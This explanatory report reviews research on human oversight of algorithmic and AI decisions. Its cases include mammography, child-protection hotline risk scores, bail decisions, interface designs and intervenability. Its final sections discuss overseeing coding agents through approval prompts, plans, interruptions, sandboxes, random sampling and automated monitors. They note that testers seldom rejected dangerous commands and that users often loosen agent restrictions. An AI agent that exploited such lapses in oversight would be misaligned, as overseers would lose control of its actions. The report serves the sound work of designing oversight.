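In these experiments, a mistake on a written case harms nobody, and doctors paid for an hour of questions may not try as hard as they would in a clinic. Trials in real care are more reassuring. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it could not test whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone, but it suggests that results like those of Dratsch and colleagues do not describe everyday screening with a good system.

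The person and the system also usually get the same information in these experiments. In practice, an overseer may know things the system does not, which is one of the best reasons to have one. Campagner and colleagues use an old term, "broken leg" cases, for those in which a person rightly overrules an algorithm. The name suggests an obvious fact that makes an otherwise sound prediction wrong, such as a broken leg that keeps someone from their usual weekly outing. Experiments that give the person and the system the same information will contain few of these cases, so they probably underestimate what a well-informed caseworker could add.

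High error rates may bias the results in the opposite direction. Advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the mammogram experiment and in half of the cases for one group in the trial of trained doctors. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so overseers in an office, where errors are rarer, might catch a smaller share of them than participants in a laboratory. A single session is also too short for people to learn a system's weaknesses, or to grow careless after months without noticing a problem.

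### What changes as the systems improve

The experiments in the meta-analysis all date from before July 2023. The newer trials described here used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and GPT-5.4, not the leading models of autumn 2026. Stronger systems should improve people's results more, compared with working alone. But if the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, there will also be more tasks where giving a person the final say produces a worse result than the system would alone.

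In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's potential detriment in 12. An overseer therefore had few errors to correct. At that error rate, someone who catches 60% of the errors reduces the total number of errors only if they keep false alarms below about 1.4%, compared with about 3.2% for the benefits tool.

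That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but in medicine they often aren't. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. They also worry that the errors of better systems are harder to notice. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare but disastrous mistakes. Overseers of strong systems could therefore do more good by looking for specific dangerous omissions, or by gathering facts the system lacks, than by giving a second opinion on every output.

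## What happens when agencies give their staff an algorithm's advice?

In most of the experiments, the person and the system had the same information. But staff who handle reports of suspected child abuse or neglect often have more information than the algorithm, because they have the caller's account of what has just happened, while the algorithm relies mainly on old records. Since 2016, several American counties have given these staff a risk score, and researchers have studied the results in working agencies, including in randomised trials.

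### How a hotline uses a risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family or close the report. State law requires an investigation for some allegations of abuse, so screeners have a choice mainly in neglect cases.

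The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports about the family and contact with the courts, to estimate how likely a court is to order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score of any child in the household.

According to a 2024 summary of research on such tools by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the software hides the score and sets the decision to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, it sets the decision to "close". Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not, so it is easier to depart from the default by investigating a report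 than by closing one. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

The department also summarises interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Screeners did not know which data went into the score, and staff sometimes reran the tool with slightly different data to try to find out.

### A fault that showed screeners the wrong scores

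For a time, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so it missed parts of some families' histories and showed screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated this as a natural experiment, because the fault had changed scores in a way that researchers could not ethically have done themselves. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

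Most of the scores shown to staff were correct or nearly correct, but some errors were large enough to add or remove a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite its name, this label meant only that a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate.

Screeners had been paying attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the calls whose correct score was high and fewer of those whose correct score was low. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Of the families in that range whom investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners therefore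 seem to have picked out families who needed help.

Screeners and supervisors were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault, though some families in the second group may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

The fault was probably easier to catch than most errors. Screeners could still see the correct family history in the county's records, and they had learned to work from those records before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterward would do as well. They counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, so the study doesn't show how often screeners notice when a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to a family's situation.

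Before the tool, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But within this group, they investigated about the same share whether the tool showed them the right score or one that was far too low, which is hard to explain if they were simply following the score. Perhaps having the tool made them pay more attention to family history in general.

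### A trial in which staff did not follow the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) found signs of something similar in a randomised trial in Colorado (in Larimer County, according to the Allegheny department). Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could see a score for some households but not others, chosen at random. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

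The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years, based mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before the team looked at the score. Teams were free to disregard the score.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. This result is less certain, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025), reported a 29% fall.

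Teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and either way they were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. A manager who judged the tool by how often teams' decisions matched the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

But the teams did choose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also seem to have come to less harm afterwards when the team had the score, which suggests that fewer children in danger went without a visit.

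Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams with access to the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior" that relate an allegation to the family's history. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. They suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a long history, so teams could focus more on what had changed. This is plausible, but the differences in wording were only about four percentage points. The trial also could not rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to consider the family's history.

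Teams have good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. The score predicts removal, but the team needs to know whether a visit would help. Of the children who scored 20, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. A team that closes such a report is not necessarily correcting an error by the tool, so the hit and false alarm rates used for the benefits office do not fit this decision well.

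Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score did better than either the teams or the algorithm would have done alone, which would be complementarity. Their evidence is promising but does not prove this. The trial directly compared teams with the score only to teams without it, because the law did not allow decisions based on the score alone. For the comparison with the algorithm alone, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, teams with the score still did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

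### A trial in which staff did more for high-scoring children

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different response in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The randomised trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services. Little changed for children at lower risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

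Staff in Northampton thus followed the score more closely than those in Larimer, probably because they faced a different decision. The Larimer teams had to judge whether a new allegation justified a visit, and the score left out the allegation. A supervisor's decision about which cases need closer scrutiny depends more on what a risk score predicts. The Larimer teams may also have had little capacity for extra investigations, so visiting more high-scoring children would have meant visiting fewer of the others. If this explanation is right, a score can improve decisions either by showing staff which children are at risk or by helping them think about something it does not measure.

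The improvements are not directly comparable. In Larimer, the number of later reports did not clearly change, and Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who sees the child and chooses to call. Foster care is a drastic step, so an increase in placements is good only if those children needed protection they could not get at home.

Other agencies may see smaller effects. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams there could see an algorithm's score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and used a less intrusive kind of investigation for more of those they did investigate, but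 they did not change how they handled higher-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan leads the development of such tools, so scepticism about them is unlikely to explain the modest result.

### What caseworkers say when they disagree with a score

The notes from Larimer record only what a team member chose to write down. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings from a separate trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and some of the teams had access to a score. They took place soon after Douglas County introduced its tool.

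Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and did not question them. They found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score clearly contradicted their view, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong instead of reconsidering. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both in favour of investigating. Across all reports, they found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

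Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound, such as that the tool could not account for a social worker's existing contact with the family. Others were based on a misunderstanding of how the tool worked. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, but several admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant.

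The transcripts do not include what later happened to the children, so they cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to stick to their decisions. The order of events may have made them less willing to change their minds. Douglas teams looked at the score after discussing the report and forming a view, while Larimer teams looked at it before deliberating. In the experiments with doctors, people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

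### When does discretion add information?

Discretion did much worse in a study of judges' bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These figures cover only the decisions in which judges overrode the algorithm.

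Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, a judge might know that a defendant has just been offered a place in a treatment programme, which could make release safer. The judge might also have read about a shocking crime by someone on bail, which could easily affect the decision even though it reveals nothing about this defendant.

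Extra information therefore helps only if it is relevant to the case, not just vivid, and the person knows what the algorithm has already taken into account. The Larimer teams met both conditions, because they had the new allegation and knew that the score left it out. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour may have been essential, and that giving an algorithm more data does not always help if people make the final decision. The Allegheny screeners likewise had a correct family history to check a faulty score against. The Douglas caseworkers had useful local knowledge but were often mistaken about what the tool had used.

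Working in a group may also help. The child-protection decisions went through a team or a supervisor. In Larimer, larger teams seemed to treat different groups of children more equally when they used the score, but Grimon and Mills warn that team size may not have been random.

People have difficulty finding out whether their overrides are any good. Allegheny's screeners hardly ever learned what happened to a family after their decision (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). An agency could track this for them, and the bail study suggests that it should look at individuals as well as averages. But some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether a person detained by a judge would have returned for trial if released, as the algorithm would have done.

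### Do scores widen racial disparities?

A tool that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudice in them. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research that found calls about Black children to be 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A score that predicts removal could repeat that pattern even if, as in Allegheny, race is not an input.

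The studies in Allegheny, Larimer and Northampton have so far found that racial gaps narrowed or stayed much the same. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%, and reduced the gap among the highest-risk reports by 6 points, or 65%. The racial gap in removals from home also appeared to shrink by about half, though this estimate is less certain.

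The reduction was largest among high-risk reports, which usually come with a default of "investigate" that leaves screeners less room to treat similar families differently. That reduction lasted, but the gap in investigations across all risk levels fell when the tool was introduced and grew again in later years. These estimates come from comparing different periods, and two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked at a shorter period, found no significant change in disparities.

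In Larimer, teams with access to the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it, at rates close to those for other children. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities.

Human discretion can reduce disparities or add to them. Grimon and Mills estimate that if staff had followed the Larimer score alone, they would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than they did. In Kentucky bail decisions, discretion seems to have added to disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright in which judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

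### Objections to scoring families at all

Some critics reject a narrower racial gap as a measure of success. NCCPR (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that Pittsburgh narrowed its gap mostly by drawing more white children into the system, when it should have drawn in fewer children of colour. This is at least partly true, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. How much the rise matters depends on whether the additional investigations protected anyone. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family that did not need one, even if investigators treat every race alike.

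Another objection is that the scores may rest on unreliable records. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) examined an older risk assessment form that more than 30 American states had adopted and that developers had since built into more complex algorithms. The form's scores did not match the risks caseworkers had described in their notes on the same families. An algorithm trained on such forms would learn from a poor account of what caseworkers saw.

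The Larimer tool relied on other data, and Grimon and Mills checked it against hospital records that its developers did not have. Children with higher scores came to more harm in each of the main racial and income groups. This supports the score's accuracy, but the concern about poverty remains because families who use public services leave more records. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research finding that some counties investigated more low-income families after adopting such tools.

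Concern about racial equity has already stopped some projects. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon stopped using its tool, and California abandoned plans for one partly for this reason. Decisions made without a score can also be unfair. In Larimer, Black children were nearly twice as likely as others to be investigated, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for predicted risk.

The Allegheny department describes discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, were mostly negative about such tools. They feared that scores would entrench racism and widen the surveillance of families, and thought the money would do more good if given directly to families. They also wanted affected families to have more of a say. The department considers many of these concerns unjustified and notes that participants did not see the evidence on racial gaps. That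 evidence partly answers the fear of racism, but it does not address whether a county should be watching so many families or whether it should spend the money on them instead.

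## Which interface designs help people to intervene?

The Larimer teams saw the score before they discussed a family, while the Douglas teams saw it afterwards and hardly ever changed their minds. The order is a design choice, and an agency can change it more easily than it can change its caseloads or the law. Most designs researchers have proposed aim to stop people from following wrong advice. But people also lose a great deal by rejecting good advice, so a design is worth having only if it helps them tell good advice from bad.

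### Explanations

An explanation should let the overseer check the system's reasoning. If the benefits tool marks a file as suspect because it has treated a season's wages as a month's income, a caseworker who sees the reason can spot the mistake. But many explanations show only how much each piece of information contributed to the result, such as 40% for income and 30% for occupation. These percentages describe the model but don't show whether the applicant is honest. They can also make unfounded advice look well founded, so that people become more likely to accept the system's advice whether it is right or wrong.

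*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that explanations improved reliance in some studies but more often made little difference or increased overreliance. One of Zhang's own experiments, in which 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession with an AI's help, suggests a reason. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but less so as they got harder, and tended to increase it for the hardest ones. People seem to need some idea of the answer before they can use an explanation to check it. This is a problem for oversight because overseers need the most help with difficult cases.

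Zhang also cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easier to verify. A note that the declared income does not match the tax record would probably do this, because the caseworker can check the record.

The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

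| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. When a right diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, they still followed it 94% of the time, which does not suggest that they checked the reasoning closely.

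Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. An analysis that adjusted for this still showed a benefit from the reasoning. But in the cases where GPT-4 was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so the figures for wrong advice come from very few patients. The reasoning also took longer to read, at about 190 words per case compared with 60 for the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 alone still did better than any group of radiologists.

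Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The ranking may also have mattered, since the first diagnosis is in effect a recommendation. The result is a warning because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses, which makes a list look like a good way to keep them open-minded.

### Confidence displays

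A system can show how likely its answer is to be right, so that people check the doubtful answers more carefully. Zhang reports that such displays have repeatedly helped people rely on AI more appropriately. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, suggests showing "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, because people often struggle to use percentages.

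A confidence display is useful only if it shows lower confidence for wrong marks than for right ones. The benefits tool is right 95% of the time, so it could display "95%" beside every mark and be correct on average, but the caseworker would still not know which 50 of the 1,000 marks were wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is more confident when it is right. On a mixed set of questions, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. When the model had to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Statistical adjustment can correct confidence that is too high across the board, but it cannot make confidence distinguish right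 answers from wrong ones if it doesn't already.

The main harm of a bad display is that it makes staff less likely to check a wrong answer when the tool marks it as high confidence. Before showing staff any confidence levels, an office can have experts assess a sample of files and then compare the error rates of answers marked "high" and "low". It should then repeat the comparison for groups such as seasonal workers, for whom the tool may give wrong answers with high confidence.

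### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that make people think before they accept advice. The interface might ask people for their own decision before showing the system's, or make them wait for the recommendation. According to Zhang, such features can reduce overreliance, but users dislike them.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn, which may be why doctors in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed kept so many of their wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions clearly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if they saw them later.

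Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office catches 40% of the wrong marks and reverses 1% of the right ones without making a first judgement. When they make one, they catch 60% and reverse 4%. They catch 30 errors instead of 20, but they also create 38 instead of about ten. Overreliance falls by a third, but applicants are worse off because the caseworker creates about 28 more errors and catches only ten more.

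The procedure also takes time, and a caseworker with nine minutes per file cannot properly assess all 1,000 applications before seeing the marks. The office could reserve the procedure for files where a wrong decision would do the most harm, but it would need a way to pick out these files without revealing their marks.

It is also unclear how long the benefits of any such design last. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. People in both groups relied more on wrong advice and decided faster as they went on. The experiment did not test cognitive forcing, but it suggests that an office should test a new design again after some months, once caseworkers are used to it.

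### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed leaving out the recommendation. In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the person considers a possible answer and the system supplies evidence for and against it. If a caseworker wondered whether an applicant had hidden some income, the system might show a large payment in August as evidence for, and a seasonal contract and the same pattern in the previous year as evidence against. With no recommendation to accept, the caseworker would have to weigh the evidence.

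Unlike confirming marks, this would keep caseworkers in practice at assessing applications. But weighing evidence takes longer than reading a mark, and a caseworker who never thinks of seasonal work may never ask for the evidence about it. The system also still selects the evidence, and a one-sided selection could mislead people as effectively as a wrong recommendation. For tasks where the AI is much more accurate than the person, withholding its answer could also deprive the person of good advice.

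Zhang arrived at a related idea by interviewing airline pilots, partly about how AI could help them decide where to divert a flight. The pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected the idea of judging each recommendation on its merits. A finished recommendation adds to their work, because they have to reason backwards from the suggested airport to whatever might justify it. Zhang therefore recommends that AI support the steps leading up to a decision and offer any recommendation only towards the end.

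The pilots described what they could work with, which is useful to know before building a cockpit system. Their views cannot show whether they would catch more errors with such a system. The Larimer trial gives some indirect support, since teams there seem to have benefited from a score that did not recommend a decision.

### Sending only some cases to a person

In the designs described so far, a person looks at every case. An organisation could instead let the system decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person.

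Suppose the benefits tool gives low confidence to 100 of its 1,000 marks, and 25 of its 50 errors are among them. If the caseworker who catches 60% of wrong marks and reverses 10% of right ones reviewed only those 100, they would catch 15 errors and create seven or eight, reducing the total from 50 to about 43. Reviewing all 1,000 would increase the total to 115. With only 100 files to review, the caseworker would also have more time for each one, and wrong marks would no longer be rare, which should make them easier to notice.

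Xu and colleagues found much smaller gains. They collected 1,586 questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and recognising suspicious behaviour by an AI. At least three people recruited online answered each question. On the 952 questions kept for the final test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between the model's answer and the majority's by confidence was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more right answers than GPT-5-mini gave alone, far too few to rule out chance.

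People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was not a good enough guide to which questions those were. However, the people had no special expertise, and a caseworker who can phone the applicant may correct many more of the AI's errors. In-Mind suggests that a system should also consider each person's strengths, which would require detailed records of everyone's performance.

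Selecting cases for review has drawbacks that average accuracy does not measure. In the benefits example, nobody would look at the 25 errors the tool made confidently. If no person reviews a file, the decision may also count as fully automated under the GDPR, which restricts such decisions. The office would therefore need to check a random sample of the tool's confident marks and give every applicant a way to reach a person.

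### Two answers, or a part of the task

In the second part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of helping people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. For the others, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. Participants then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and GPT-5-mini combined the results into a final answer.

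On the 122 questions in the final test, the two suggested answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of overreliance. In individual answers, they found that people tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was right. But on average, wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate than they were without help. A more cautious reading is that the suggestions gave people right answers they didn't have, without making them clearly better at finding the AI's errors.

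Participants who worked on subtasks did not show the same gap between questions the AI had got right and wrong, which suggests that they relied on it less blindly. It's hard to say why, because the paper is inconsistent about whether they saw the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks. If they did not, the improvement may have come from hiding the AI's answers rather than from dividing up the work.

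The results also varied greatly by subject. Subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but reduced it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from small groups of questions. Subtasks made no difference when people read transcripts to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini had based those subtasks on the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none covered the assistant's behaviour.

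A benefits office could make the same mistake by asking one caseworker to check the dates and another to check the sums. Both could do this perfectly without anyone asking whether the applicant's job explains the payment. Someone therefore has to be responsible for assessing the whole case, and it probably should not be the system that divided it up.

### Intervening without switching the system off

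Caseworkers who have recognised an error need a way to act on it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that designers should plan for this from the start. The preprint appeared in July 2026, but it reproduces a published book chapter and builds on a 2017 paper that Herrmann wrote with Albrecht Schmidt.

*Intervenability* means that a system gives people a range of ways to change what it does for a limited time or in a particular case, before it returns to normal. Herrmann uses the example of trucks that brake automatically when a car gets too close. At motorway entrances, cars often pull in just ahead of a truck and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the brake assistant off and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant briefly, then restore it and notify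 the driver. An emergency stop is too drastic for this, and people hesitate to use one if restarting the system is a lot of work.

Herrmann's six levels of intervention are ordered by how much planning they require. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Level | What a caseworker could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put a decision on hold until a missing payslip arrives |
| 2 | Reverse the mark on one file |
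| 3 | Correct the income data for one file and have the tool assess it again |
| 4 | Try a different income threshold on the file to see how the mark changes |
| 5 | Relax the income rule for seasonal workers until the end of the harvest |
| 6 | Hold several linked applications and consider how a change to one would affect the others |

Most decision support tools in the experiments offered only the second level. The fourth level is especially interesting for oversight because it lets people learn how a system behaves. A caseworker who removes the August payment and sees the mark change to "sound" learns more about the tool than they would from most written explanations.

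Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues, who also include having a system retrained. Herrmann calls lasting changes "reconfiguration" and wants interventions to lead to them. For example, if caseworkers keep relaxing the same rule for seasonal workers, the office should change the rule. This requires software that records each intervention and lets people note their reasons, and someone has to review the records. The system could also propose changes, but people would decide whether to adopt them.

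The higher levels have their own risks. If one caseworker relaxes a rule for a month, two applicants with identical circumstances may get different decisions, and a colleague who doesn't know about the change may misread the marks. Herrmann therefore wants interfaces to show everyone affected when an intervention begins and ends, and to let people undo its effects. Managers would have to decide who may use each level, and they would have to support staff who intervene.

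The proposal is still untested. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind and that laboratory studies are difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. The most practical part of the proposal is the record of repeated interventions, which an office could start keeping with its existing software.

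### When the system acts instead of advising

A caseworker who receives a wrong mark can think about it before anything happens to the applicant. That changes if the benefits office adopts an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agent might request missing documents, correct records and suspend payments, and some of these actions would be hard to undo.

Programmers already oversee agents like this, which write software, run commands and change files on a computer. The simplest safeguard is an approval prompt, which makes the agent wait until the user allows the next action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, just as a low override rate doesn't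 prove that staff in the benefits office are.

Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. It had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and at some point in each session the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures probably overstate the problem for people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own at risk and knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. The company also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. Still, the decline over a session fits what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance, and even the early figure is low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

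People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Users review a plan once, while it is still easy to change course, and the plan concerns what they want to achieve, which they know better than anyone. A single command may be hard to judge without knowing what the agent is trying to do. However, we can't tell from the 39% figure whether users reject the right plans, and an agent may have to depart from its plan when something unexpected happens. The benefits office could ask its agent to present a plan for each unusual case and to return for approval before any change that affects a payment.

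Users can also let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. According to Blockchain News, a less reliable outlet, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. It also reports that interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns.

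This looks like a move from approving each output to monitoring the system as it runs, which may be sensible because experienced users should know better when the agent needs correcting. But people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, or may give it harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted in time. Interrupting helps only if the user is watching and the action can still be stopped or reversed.

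### Limits set beforehand, and samples checked afterwards

An organisation can rely less on people watching an agent constantly if it decides in advance what the agent may do. OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex, with a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that determines where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. A separate policy sets out when the agent must ask for approval. In the benefits office, the agent might be able to draft a letter or request a document on its own but be technically unable to stop a payment.

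A limit of this kind works just as well when people are tired, but someone has to foresee what the agent will need and what could go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. Users also loosen restrictions that get in their way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permission to run certain commands, and in most cases the permission was broad enough to allow almost anything. An office should therefore make limits easy to adjust for a good reason, but should not let caseworkers remove them on their own.

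Checking a random sample of completed actions can show how often an agent goes wrong, but it will miss most individual errors. Suppose the benefits agent takes 10,000 actions a month and ten of them are harmful. A supervisor who checks 500 actions at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the harmful ones. Sampling therefore suits actions that the office can reverse, while irreversible actions, such as sending an applicant's medical file to the wrong person, need a limit or a check beforehand.

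### AI help for the reviewer

AI can also help people decide which actions to review. Suppose ten of the agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and an automated check catches nine but also flags 40 harmless ones. A supervisor who reviews only the flagged actions will see 49 instead of 10,000, and almost one in five will be harmful instead of one in a thousand.

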